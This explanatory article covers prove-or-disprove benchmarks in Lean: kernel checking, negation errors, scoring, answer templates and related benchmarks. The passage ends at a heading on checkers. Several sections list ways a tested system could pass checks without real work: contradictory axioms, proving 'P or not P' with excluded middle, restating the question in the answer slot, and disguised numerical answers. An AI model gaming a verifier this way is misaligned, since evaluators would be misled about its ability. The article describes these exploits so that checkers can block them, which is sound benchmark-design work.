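# Prove-or-disprove tasks: testing AI on formal statements whose truth is unknown

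## What is a prove-or-disprove task?

A prove-or-disprove task gives an AI system a mathematical statement and asks it to prove either that the statement is true or that it is false. Both the statement and the proof are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical reasoning step by step. Because a program checks the proof, no human has to grade it, and nobody has to know the answer in advance. The task can use a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades, or a statement that a program has just generated.

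Each statement posed in this way is an *item*. A system *resolves* an item by submitting an accepted proof of either the statement (a *proof*) or its negation (a *disproof*). If it does neither within its *budget* (the limit on money, time or attempts), the item stays *unresolved*.

### Statements and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other mathematicians and leave out whatever the reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, computers do the checking because there are too many steps to check by hand. The programs they use are called proof assistants. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura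 introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

In Lean, statements and proofs are both code. Values in a program have types. For example, 7 has the type "whole number", and a program that treats it as text won't compile. As Lean's official tutorial explains, Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. If the statement is false, its type has no values, so no one can write a proof of it. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a piece of code has the right type, which computers are very good at.

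A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. "Not p" is defined as "p implies False", where False is a statement with no proof. Disproving p therefore means assuming p and deriving a contradiction.

Hardly anyone writes such code out in full. People and AI systems mostly write *tactics*, short commands like "do the arithmetic" or "split into cases", which Lean expands into the complete proof. The programs that carry out these commands can be long and have bugs, but this doesn't matter much because the finished proof must still be checked by the *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. For a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the submitted proof, compares it with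 the type the user declared, which is the statement, and accepts the proof if the two match.

Lean is attractive for testing AI because its small kernel can reliably check a proof no matter how unreliable the proof's author is. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models write prose proofs that look fine but contain subtle errors, and that finding those errors takes expensive expert time.

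The kernel leaves two things unchecked, though. One is the choice of axioms. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, which means assuming something without proof. A user who declares a contradiction as an axiom can then derive 1 = 0, and the kernel will accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Evaluations therefore run every submission through a *checker*, software outside the tested system that, among other things, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

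The other is meaning. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. If someone tries to write a conjecture in Lean and writes a different one by mistake, the kernel will still check proofs of the wrong one.

### Mathlib and autoformalization

The kernel has no built-in definition of a prime number, a graph or an integral. People have to write these definitions in Lean, and most of the ones mathematicians need are in *Mathlib*, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017. By Hales's count, it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

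Definitions matter most when posing a task. A sample on Lean's website defines a number n as prime if 1 < n and no k with 1 < k < n divides n. Without the condition 1 < n, 0 and 1 would also count as prime, which would quietly change the meaning of every statement that uses the definition. Mathlib also limits what a benchmark can contain. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) lists this among the format's drawbacks, since a conjecture qualifies only if it can be stated with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps a few short extra ones.

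Until recently, people translated mathematics into Lean and similar languages by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. *Autoformalization* is the same translation done by machine, and according to Hales it became practical in 2026. For example, Anthropic's project generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

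Those projects translated whole proofs. A prove-or-disprove task needs much less, since only the statement has to go into Lean, and that is often just a few lines. It's therefore cheap to make items in quantity: Tsoukalas and colleagues had the language model Gemini translate 492 open questions about integer sequences. (It is also easy to get them wrong. A short statement with a slip in it is a *misformalization*, and there is no proof alongside it to show that something is off.)

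### A small task from start to finish

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Propositions*, use it to teach students at MIT what a proposition is. As a prove-or-disprove item it might look like this:

```lean
theorem always_prime : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry
```

The part between the first colon and `:=` is the statement. ∀ means "for every", ℕ means the natural numbers (which in Lean start at 0), and `Nat.Prime` is Mathlib's definition of a prime. The proof goes after `:= by`. `sorry` is a placeholder that lets the file compile without a proof, and the system's job is to replace it with one.

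A sensible system would begin by trying some numbers. At n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime. The values stay prime through n = 39, where the value is 1601. After forty primes in a row, the natural guess is that the claim is true.

Suppose the system stops there and answers "true". It gets nothing, as it would for any answer without a proof. Suppose it does something more respectable and proves what it has actually seen:

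```lean
theorem first_forty : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 40 → Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro n hn
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

This theorem is valid. The tactic `interval_cases` splits the claim into forty cases, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic in each. But it gets no credit, because it adds the condition `n < 40`, which is not in the statement that the task posed.

No amount of further effort on this side will help, because the claim is false. At n = 40 the value is 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 · 41 + 41 = 41², or 1681. A system that tries one more number sees this and can change sides:

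```lean
theorem not_always_prime : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The statement is the original with ¬ ("not") in front. The line `intro h` assumes that the original claim holds and names this assumption `h`. The next line applies `h` to the number 40, which gives the claim that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. Then `norm_num` computes the sum, 1681, and shows that it is not prime, which contradicts the claim. The kernel accepts this proof, so the system has resolved the item with a disproof.

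Lehman and colleagues conclude that checking finitely many cases, however many, can't establish a claim about infinitely many. The counterexample here is easy to find, since it comes right after the point where a quick check would stop. Others are much harder to find. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three positive fourth powers, and Noam Elkies refuted this 218 years later. One counterexample is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. The equation 313(x³ + y³) = z³ also has solutions in positive integers, but the smallest has more than 1,000 digits. A system that relied on trying numbers one after another would never disprove the claim that this equation has no such solutions.

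Statements are easy to negate incorrectly. The negation of "n² + n + 41 is always prime" is "for some n, n² + n + 41 is not prime", not "n² + n + 41 is never prime", which is also false. A single counterexample is therefore enough to disprove the original statement. Disproving a claim that something exists requires a proof that covers every case. For example, the negation of "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which is Goldbach's conjecture. So depending on how a statement is phrased, disproving it can mean finding one number or proving a theorem that may be as hard as any in mathematics.

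### The scoring rule

An accepted proof or disproof earns one point. A bare verdict of "true" or "false" earns nothing, as does giving no answer. A system's score is the fraction of items it resolves. Adamczewski scores *OEIS Open* this way and caps a system's spending at $50 or $200 per conjecture.

Someone who answers a 100-question true-or-false quiz by tossing a coin will get about 50 answers right, so a score of 60 is hard to interpret. The same person would score 0 on a prove-or-disprove test, where a correct guess is useful only for deciding whether to work on a proof or a disproof.

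The usual rule has no penalty for failed attempts, so a system can alternate between trying to prove the statement and trying to prove its negation, and lose only budget. It can't succeed at both unless Lean itself or the checker is faulty, because a proof of p and a proof of "not p" together give a proof of False.

There is also no partial credit. A system that finds a correct argument but fails to express it in Lean gets 0, the same as a system with no idea at all. Adamczewski mentions another case, in which a system proves that an obscure conjecture would imply a famous open problem. Mathematicians would often accept that as an answer to the obscure conjecture for the time being, but it still earns 0.

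### Where the format comes from

"Prove or disprove" is an old instruction in mathematics, familiar from exercise sheets. Some of the most famous problems have nearly the same form. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, has four alternatives: two in which the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and two in which they can break down. As *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures in Lean, recounts, OpenAI announced a proof of the two breakdown alternatives, with a Lean version that took its statement from the collection. (The fit with prove-or-disprove isn't exact. The breakdown alternatives allow an outside force on the fluid and the smoothness alternatives don't, so they are not strict negations of each other. In a Lean item the second target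 is the exact negation of the first.)

*Prove or Disprove*, Ralf Stephan's 2004 list of just over a hundred conjectures, is probably the closest ancestor of the current benchmarks. Stephan was an associate editor of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database that records the opening terms of sequences such as the primes or the Fibonacci numbers and was then nearing its 100,000th entry. For two years, Stephan ran home-made programs on a file containing only the numbers. One program added the differences between successive terms of each sequence to the data and sorted everything, so that Stephan could scroll through and spot matching sequences next to each other. Another applied a range of transformations to a core set of sequences and produced a 370-megabyte file to search. A third kind of scan looked for sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier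 ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers.

Every match suggested a conjecture, but many were trivial or duplicates. The ones on the list range from easy to difficult. One is that the remainders of the Fibonacci numbers when divided by 9 repeat with period 24. Another is that if seven consecutive numbers all have the same number of divisors, the smallest leaves remainder 5 when divided by 16. Stephan had checked the conjectures numerically "to some degree" and left the proofs to others.

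A program finds many pairs of sequences whose first few dozen terms agree, but as with n² + n + 41, nobody can tell from those terms whether the pattern continues forever. The title *Prove or Disprove* is therefore accurate. Researchers are still working on some of these conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* included one of Stephan's OEIS conjectures in its fixed test set of 100 open problems, and AI-assisted work has since settled it.

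Stephan's readers had no automatic way to check their proofs. In 2026, benchmarks in Lean adopted the same kind of task and added an automatic checker. Tsoukalas and colleagues let their system answer an open question with "True" or "False" and then required it to prove the answer. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* poses the same set of OEIS conjectures to general-purpose language models, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder set of 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

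Such a test raises three questions. What work does the format save, compared with tests that need an answer key or an expert grader? What does it leave unresolved, given that an unanswered item could mean the system was too weak, the budget was too small, or neither a proof nor a disproof exists? And what does the score mean, when 30 points out of 100 could come from thirty deep theorems, thirty lucky counterexamples, or thirty badly translated statements?

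## Why does nobody need to know beforehand whether a statement is true?

The format mainly saves the test-maker from having to prepare an answer key. In an ordinary proving test, the task is to prove each statement, so the test-maker has to make sure that every statement is true. A prove-or-disprove test doesn't have that requirement, so it can use open conjectures.

### The ceiling on a proving test

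No system can prove a false statement, so every system scores zero on any false item in a proving test. If 70 of 100 items are true, a perfect system scores 70. The fraction of true items in a set is its *true share*, written π, and it is also the highest possible score on a proving test. Nobody knows π for a set of open conjectures, so a score of 65 could come from a system that proved nearly all the true statements or from one that missed a third of them.

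False items do more harm when a language model grades proofs written in prose. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes solvers that invented algebraic facts to "prove" a false statement. Nearly every frontier model acting as judge gave these proofs 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1. On another faulty item, a solver correctly pointed out that half of the claim was false, and the judge deducted marks because the question seemed to require a proof of the whole claim. Lean's kernel would have rejected the proofs that used invented facts, but the item they were written for would still have been unsolvable.

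So the maker of a proving test has to keep false statements out. Checking examples isn't enough, since n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. To be certain of a claim about infinitely many cases, you normally have to prove it, so the test can contain only statements that somebody has already proved. Such a test is fine as an exam, but it's a poor way to find out whether a system can prove statements nobody has proved before.

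A test-maker who asks experts which conjectures are probably true still risks asking for a proof of a false one, as a problem in the Erdős benchmark shows. It concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines) and how many colours are needed to colour the points so that joined points always differ. Suppose that, in an infinite graph, two colours are enough for any finite piece with n points after deleting at most f(n) lines, where f(n) grows to infinity. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph can need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if f grows slowly enough. If a test had asked for a proof of the conjecture, every AI would have scored zero on that item.

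### Accepting both directions

Either the statement or its negation is true, so if a proof of the negation also earns the point, there is always a true side to prove, and π no longer limits the score. (A few statements may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither side has a proof.) The test-maker doesn't need to know beforehand which side is true, because an accepted proof establishes it.

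The Hadwiger–Nelson problem shows the difference well. It asks how many colours it takes to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A question with a number as its answer isn't a prove-or-disprove item, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned it into three: the number is exactly 5, it is exactly 6, it is exactly 7. Two of these statements must be false, and nobody knows which two. A proving test with all three would contain two dead items that its maker couldn't find and remove. With both directions allowed, a system can earn a point on each of them. (They aren't worth the same to a mathematician, though. Proving one settles all three, while disproving one leaves the other two open.)

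Accepting both proofs and disproofs isn't enough, because something has to check the submissions. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tried this kind of task without a proof checker. They sampled 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and asked GPT models to prove or refute each one in ordinary prose. Unresolved conjectures went on to a stronger model, for up to three passes. The median cost was under $2 per conjecture in each pass. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed review by a fresh copy of the same model.

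Nobody knows how many of the 125 are correct. Jenne and colleagues wanted to study what kind of solutions the models produce, so they left expert verification out of scope and called the results candidate solutions. Scoring them would require either a specialist to check each one or a formal statement and a proof in Lean for each.

### What other sources of hard items cost

The easiest way to get true statements is to keep the ones that a machine has already proved. *ProofEvolve* (2026), for example, took statements from the Lean Workbook collection, along with proofs generated by an earlier system. It rechecked everything and kept 20,554 pairs of statement and proof. Each statement is certainly true, but a test made from them would contain only statements that the earlier system could prove.

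Filtering newly generated conjectures in this way has the same problem. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a prover gets up to 16 tries at each conjecture and is told to return an empty answer if it judges the conjecture unprovable. The filter therefore discards both false conjectures and true ones that are too hard for the prover. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) acknowledges that the conjectures its automatic tools can't prove may be of either kind. These unproved conjectures are the most valuable items for testing stronger systems, and a prove-or-disprove test can keep them all.

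A program can also work forwards, starting from known facts and applying valid steps, so that every statement it reaches is a theorem with a proof. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) produced 4.7 million theorems this way, and *Alchemy* (2024) made new theorems by altering those in Mathlib.

This gets round the ceiling to some extent. A long chain of easy steps might end at a theorem whose proof is hard to rediscover, just as two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. But nobody chooses where the chain ends. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, ran a theorem prover with no goal, so it derived consequences of a set of axioms until it ran out of time. Many of the results were trivial, redundant or unwieldy, so they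 ranked the theorems with a program that estimates how interesting each one is, partly from how rarely its concepts appear together in the axioms. They don't claim that the ranking matches a mathematician's taste. Nobody can use this method to pose Goldbach's conjecture, because the program would have to prove it first.

A test can also ask for an object instead of a proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems (an earlier version had 101). Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. Many of the others ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. Some ask for a construction that beats the published record, or for an object that nobody has found yet. A short program checks each answer, without Lean or a referee. The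 best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 problems, including six of those without known solutions.

For a formula, though, the program only compares its value with a reference value, to at most 20 digits. A match doesn't prove the formula correct, and Wang and colleagues say it is best regarded as a strong conjecture. A system can also get the digits right by illegitimate means, such as numerical integration presented as a formula, so a language model inspects every answer for forbidden operations. It flagged 50 numerically correct answers from one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the best model solved 13 problems. This benchmark therefore also depends on a language model's judgement, though for a narrower job than grading a proof.

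The bigger limitation is that the check can confirm an example but not that no example exists. One HorizonMath problem concerns Latin squares, which here are 10 × 10 grids with each digit once in every row and column. It asks for three Latin squares such that overlaying any two produces all 100 pairs of digits. If a system finds three such squares, a program can confirm them immediately, but a system that proved none exist would get no credit. In Lean, the same question is an ordinary prove-or-disprove item, so a proof of either answer would count.

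FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems from working mathematicians, has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the unsolvable fraction is "very likely at least 10% and probably (hopefully) less than 40%", which is 5 to 20 of the 50. Epoch left out problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, like finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept many where opinion is unsettled. The program can't check a conventional proof that an object doesn't exist, so Epoch waits for mathematicians to accept such a proof before updating the benchmark.

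Each problem also needs its own checking program. A call for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, asks contributors for this program with documentation and test cases, along with a history of the problem and a precise prompt. But according to Adamczewski, two problems were removed from the set in July 2026 because their checkers didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

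Epoch AI didn't use Lean here because some of the problems are hard to state in it, and because Epoch wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization. It's also very hard to predict how much work it will take to formalize a solution that nobody has seen. Prove-or-disprove tasks have these drawbacks. A system that finds the three Latin squares only has to print them, whereas one with a correct ten-page argument may have to formalize a lot of background mathematics in Lean before it gets any credit.

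The remaining option is to use results that somebody has proved but not published. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research to the First Proof project, all with solutions that have never been online, so no model has had access to them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages. For seven of the ten, at least one system's solution received a passing grade.

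Grading the 39 submissions took thirty expert referees, with two or three on each, and referees must grade each new system's submissions too. The experts don't always agree. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the grades, it excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors and then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 out of roughly 30. However, referees notice things that a Lean checker doesn't check for, such as when several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it.

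First Proof is also limited to problems that a human has already solved with a short proof. The third round, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system, and that the best system solved nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, a test on which the best system gets 9 out of 10 leaves little room to measure improvement. The organizers can look for harder problems, but only among those that mathematicians have recently solved.

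### Why not just ask for a verdict?

Grading a test that only asks whether each statement is true or false requires the right answers, so the test is again limited to statements whose truth is already known. Quesnel and Sileo include such a task, in which a model must say whether certain premises imply a theorem. The theorem prover Vampire determines the answers in advance, and they are reliable only up to its time limit. Nobody could grade answers about open conjectures until mathematicians had settled them.

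Guessing is the other problem. In the 100-question quiz described earlier, the coin's average of 50 comes with a standard deviation of 5, and about one coin in 35 scores 60 or more. Suppose a system knows k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

k + (100 − k)/2 = 50 + k/2.

A score of 60 therefore suggests that the system knows 20 answers. But luck typically moves the score up or down by four or five points, so 60 is within two standard deviations of the expected score for a system that knows anywhere from 0 to about 36 answers. When a proof is required, a system that can resolve k items scores k.

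Scoring only the verdicts also rewards a system for knowing what share of the statements are true. If 80 of the 100 statements are true, a system that always answers "true" scores 80 without reading any of them. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would lower the average score for guessing by coin flip to 0, but the standard deviation would rise to 10, so a guesser could still score 15 or more by luck.

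Even an honest correct verdict can rest on bad reasoning. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) had models judge whether proofs were valid, and its results indicate that they can reach the right verdict for wrong or incomplete reasons. A test that scores only the verdict would give those answers full credit.

Lean's automatic tactics can prove some statements unaided, so a script that ran them on every statement and its negation would resolve those items without any mathematical insight. The baseline for a prove-or-disprove test is therefore that script's score, rather than the zero that a coin flip would get. The script's score is close to zero only if somebody has removed the trivial items.

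### What somebody still has to check

*LeanConjecturer* does that screening by running one such tactic, `aesop`, on every conjecture it generates. It also checks for duplicates in Mathlib and in its own earlier output. Neither check requires knowing whether a hard conjecture is true.

Nobody needs to know whether an open conjecture is true, but somebody has to check that it is open, since a system might otherwise reproduce a published proof from its training data. Jenne and colleagues first had a small language model pick out conjectures that papers presented as open. A stronger model then checked 2,261 of these and rejected 337, or about 15%. A conjecture may also be settled after this check, and its proof can then end up in the training data of later models. Adamczewski suggests dropping such items and comparing all models on the rest.

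The Lean statement must also accurately express the conjecture. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that although Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no journal referee, its effective referees were the people who had written and checked Mathlib's version of the hypothesis years earlier. Most formal statements get far less attention. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

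Difficulty is harder to check in advance. A First Proof contributor has solved the problem and can say how long it took, but people can only give opinions about how hard an open conjecture is. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* and calls the selection a very personal and subjective judgement. He and Adamczewski acknowledge that some of them may have surprisingly simple solutions.

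Such opinions do seem to carry some information. HorizonMath sorts its unsolved problems into three levels of expected difficulty. Models later solved three problems from the easiest level, three from the middle one and none from the hardest. But six problems is a small sample, and a test-maker can't predict from the levels whether next month's model will solve half the set or none of it.

Test-makers find out which items are easy by running AI systems on them. LeanEval, a benchmark on Lean's website that consists mostly of theorems with known proofs, typically drops a candidate item if an AI prover called Aristotle solves it in a single query. This keeps out easy items, but it makes the test depend on the system used for screening. Aristotle is now at a disadvantage on the leaderboard because problems it solved during screening were removed.

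## How is the negation written, and what must the checker refuse?

The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime was easy to negate by putting ¬ in front of it, because the whole claim came after the colon. But most Lean theorems list their variables and assumptions before the colon, and the negation has to cover those too.

Take the false claim that every prime number is odd:

```lean
theorem prime_odd (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime n) : Odd n := by
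  sorry
```

Here `(n : ℕ)` introduces a number n, and `(h : Nat.Prime n)` assumes that n is prime. For Lean, this is a single statement: "for every n, if n is prime, then n is odd". To negate it, move everything behind the colon and put ¬ in front:

```lean
theorem not_prime_odd : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime n → Odd n := by
  sorry
```

The negation of "every prime is odd" is "some prime is not odd", which has a short proof, since 2 is prime and not odd. In general, the negation of "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)" is "some x satisfies H(x) and not C(x)". The counterexample has to satisfy the hypothesis, so 4 doesn't work here because it isn't prime.

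A common error is to leave the first part alone and negate only what follows the colon:

```lean
theorem wrong_negation (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime n) : ¬ Odd n := by
  sorry
```

This says that no prime is odd, which is false because of 3. So `prime_odd` and `wrong_negation` are both unprovable, and an item with these two targets would stay unresolved forever, although the question is trivial. There are four possible cases:

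| Which x satisfy H(x)? | Original statement | Only C negated | Correct negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some do, and all of those satisfy C | true | false | false |
| Some do, and only part of those satisfy C | false | false | true |
| Some do, and none of those satisfy C | false | true | true |
| None do | true | true | false |

The bottom row covers contradictory hypotheses, such as n < 3 together with n > 5. Lean can derive anything from a contradiction, so a system could prove both the original statement and the faulty negation. With the correct negation, it can prove only the original, because a counterexample would have to be both below 3 and above 5. The problem in the third row is subtler, because the faulty negation is true there, but proving it requires an argument about every x when a single counterexample should have been enough.

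### Variables that are easy to overlook

The ¬ must also cover the parts of a Lean statement that are easy to miss. Curly brackets, as in `{n : ℕ}`, mark an implicit variable, which Lean fills in from the context when someone uses the theorem. Square brackets, as in `[Group G]`, mark a type-class argument, here a group structure on G, which Lean searches for automatically. A file can also declare a variable once at the top, and Lean then adds it to the theorems below that mention it. To refute a claim about all groups, for example, a system has to supply both a set and a group operation on it.

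*Formal Conjectures* corrected one such case, an Erdős problem about whether, for every k ≥ 4, certain graphs exist that need k colours. In the original Lean version, the set of points V was a variable shared by the whole file, so a suitable graph had to exist on any given V. A V with a single point would have ruled out the answer "yes". In the corrected version, a suitable graph only has to exist on some V.

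Universe levels can also make the negation wrong, though this is rarer. Lean sorts types into levels to avoid the paradoxes that come with a set of all sets. Ordinary types like ℕ are at level 0, the type of all level-0 types is at level 1, and so on. A theorem can leave its level open as a variable u, and its claim must then hold for every u. The negation should be that the claim fails for some u, but Lean has no way to write "for some u". Putting ¬ in front means that the claim fails for every u, which is too strong. For example, the claim that every type at level u has the same size as some type at level 0 is true for u = 0 and false for every higher level, so neither the claim nor its ¬ version has a proof. Conjectures about numbers or finite graphs don't have this problem, and a test-maker can prevent it by fixing the level.

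### Why not pose "P or not P"?

It would be convenient to write a single theorem, "P or not P", and let the system prove whichever half it can. Unfortunately, that theorem has a one-line proof for every P:

```lean
theorem no_work_needed (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬ P := Classical.em P
```

`Classical.em` is the law of excluded middle, which Lean derives from its standard axioms. With this line, a system could "resolve" Goldbach's conjecture and every other item in the set without showing whether any of them is true. In constructive logic, which lacks this law, proving "P or not P" outright requires proving either P or not P. But banning the law would also prevent the system from using much of Mathlib, which relies on it freely.

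So the system has to choose outside the formal logic whether to prove or disprove P. The test-maker writes two target theorems, P and ¬P, and the checker accepts a proof of either. *Formal Conjectures* now states yes-or-no questions this way. The file contains P, and to answer "no", a system replaces it with ¬P and proves that.

### Filling in an answer

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a different template, a single theorem of the form "answer ↔ P", where ↔ means "if and only if" and the system may edit the answer. Setting the answer to `True` makes the theorem equivalent to P, and setting it to `False` makes the theorem equivalent to ¬P.

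Their published example is Erdős problem 125, which concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning roughly that their share of all numbers never falls towards zero. The agent received a Lean file with markers around the answer and around the proof, and could change only the text between them. One of its drafts had `True` as the answer and another had `False`. The successful draft used `False` and proved that the lower density is zero. In this format, the agent can switch from the statement to its negation by changing one word, and a separate validator checks that the rest of the statement is unchanged.

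The slot is also a weak point because it can hold any statement, including P. "P if and only if P" is true whether or not P is true, and Lean accepts it at once. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Lean can confirm that an answer leads to a valid proof, but not that the answer is mathematically meaningful. The checker must therefore require the literal word `True` or `False`. Searching the slot for a copy of P wouldn't be enough, because P can be reworded in endless ways.

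The template also makes it easier to negate only the conclusion by accident. Erdős problem 274 asks whether any group can be split into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) that all have different sizes. An early Lean version introduced the group G before the colon and then stated "G has such a splitting ↔ answer". With `True`, this claims that every group with more than one element has such a splitting. That's false, because a group with two elements splits only into two cosets of size 1. With `False`, it claims that no group has one. Suppose that some exotic group does have such a splitting, so that the right answer is "yes". Then neither word gives a provable theorem. The corrected version moves G inside and asks whether there is a group with such a splitting. (The early version also used the wrong notion of "split".)

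The maintainers have since dropped the template from the main repository, partly because of such slips and partly to better support external checkers like Comparator. These checkers require an identical statement, so they work best when no part of the statement is editable.

### Questions that ask for a number

The answer to many problems is a value instead of a yes or no. *Formal Conjectures* gives each of these problems a definition with a blank for the value and a theorem stating that the value is correct. The definition fixes the type of the answer in advance. Without a fixed type, a system could complete "1 / 2 * 2 = blank" with either 1 as a fraction or 0 as a natural number, and both would pass, because Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0 in the natural numbers.

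Fixing the answer's type doesn't stop a system from restating the question as its answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "find all real x such that x² = 4". A prover can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4", and Lean accepts this. The same can happen when the answer must be a natural number, because "the smallest n with property P" has that type in Lean. The safeguard is again to restrict the form of the answer, for example to numbers written in digits.

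#### The Hadwiger–Nelson items

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the slot altogether when they split the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, on colouring the plane, into its three items (exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7 colours). A full solution is worth three points, one for a proof and two for disproofs. What a system gets for partial progress depends on what it finds out:

| What the system shows | Items it can resolve | Values still possible |
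|---|---|---|
| Six colours are enough | disproof of "exactly 7" | 5 or 6 |
| Five colours are not enough | disproof of "exactly 5" | 6 or 7 |
| Both of the above | all three | 6 |
| Five colours are enough | all three | 5 |
| Six colours are not enough | all three | 7 |

The last two rows involve extra work. A system that finds a way to colour the plane with five colours can immediately disprove "exactly 6" and "exactly 7". To prove "exactly 5", it must also show in Lean that four colours aren't enough, a known result that relies on a graph with hundreds of points. A system that rules out six colours has less to add, because it only needs the well-known colouring with seven to prove "exactly 7".

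Three points are 4.4% of the benchmark's 68 items, which is more than the best system scored in the first evaluation. Bloom otherwise picked problems so that solving one wouldn't immediately solve another, and these three are the exception. They aren't quite a gift, though. Each item gets its own attempt, so a system presumably has to find and formalize the same argument three times. A single disproof earns 1.5%, the same as the solution of any other problem on the list, even though the original question stays open. (It's also possible that the usual axioms of mathematics don't determine the number, in which case at least two of the items have no solution.)

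#### Several candidate answers at once

Splitting a question into items works when there are three possible values. If there are many, a language model usually suggests several candidate answers first, a second model writes a Lean statement for each, and a prover tries to prove the statements one after another. If the translations are right, only the statement with the correct answer has a proof.

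Lin and colleagues trained a prover to handle all candidate answers together. It receives one statement with a blank for the answer, along with the list of candidates, and returns a proof and the values for which the proof should work. Lean then checks only these values. The prover may suggest a value that isn't on the list only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, which keeps it from restating the question as its answer.

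The test covered 630 problems from school competitions and a standard test set, with a limit of eight prover calls per problem. When the candidates came from the weakest language model, the smaller of the two provers proved the correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with the joint method and 34.6% with the one-by-one procedure. Averaged over both provers, the joint method needed about a sixth as much generated text to reach the same accuracy.

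The method also exposes bad translations. One problem is to find how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. When a problem has a single answer and two values pass, the Lean statement must be wrong. This test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by three openly available translation models, and 1.8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are lower bounds on the share of wrong statements, since a wrong statement can still have only one solution.

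During training, the prover earned its highest reward when one proof worked for two or more different answers. That reward makes sense for a tool that audits statements, but it would be unwelcome in training a system under test, because the system would learn to look for faulty items.

### What SafeVerify and Comparator require

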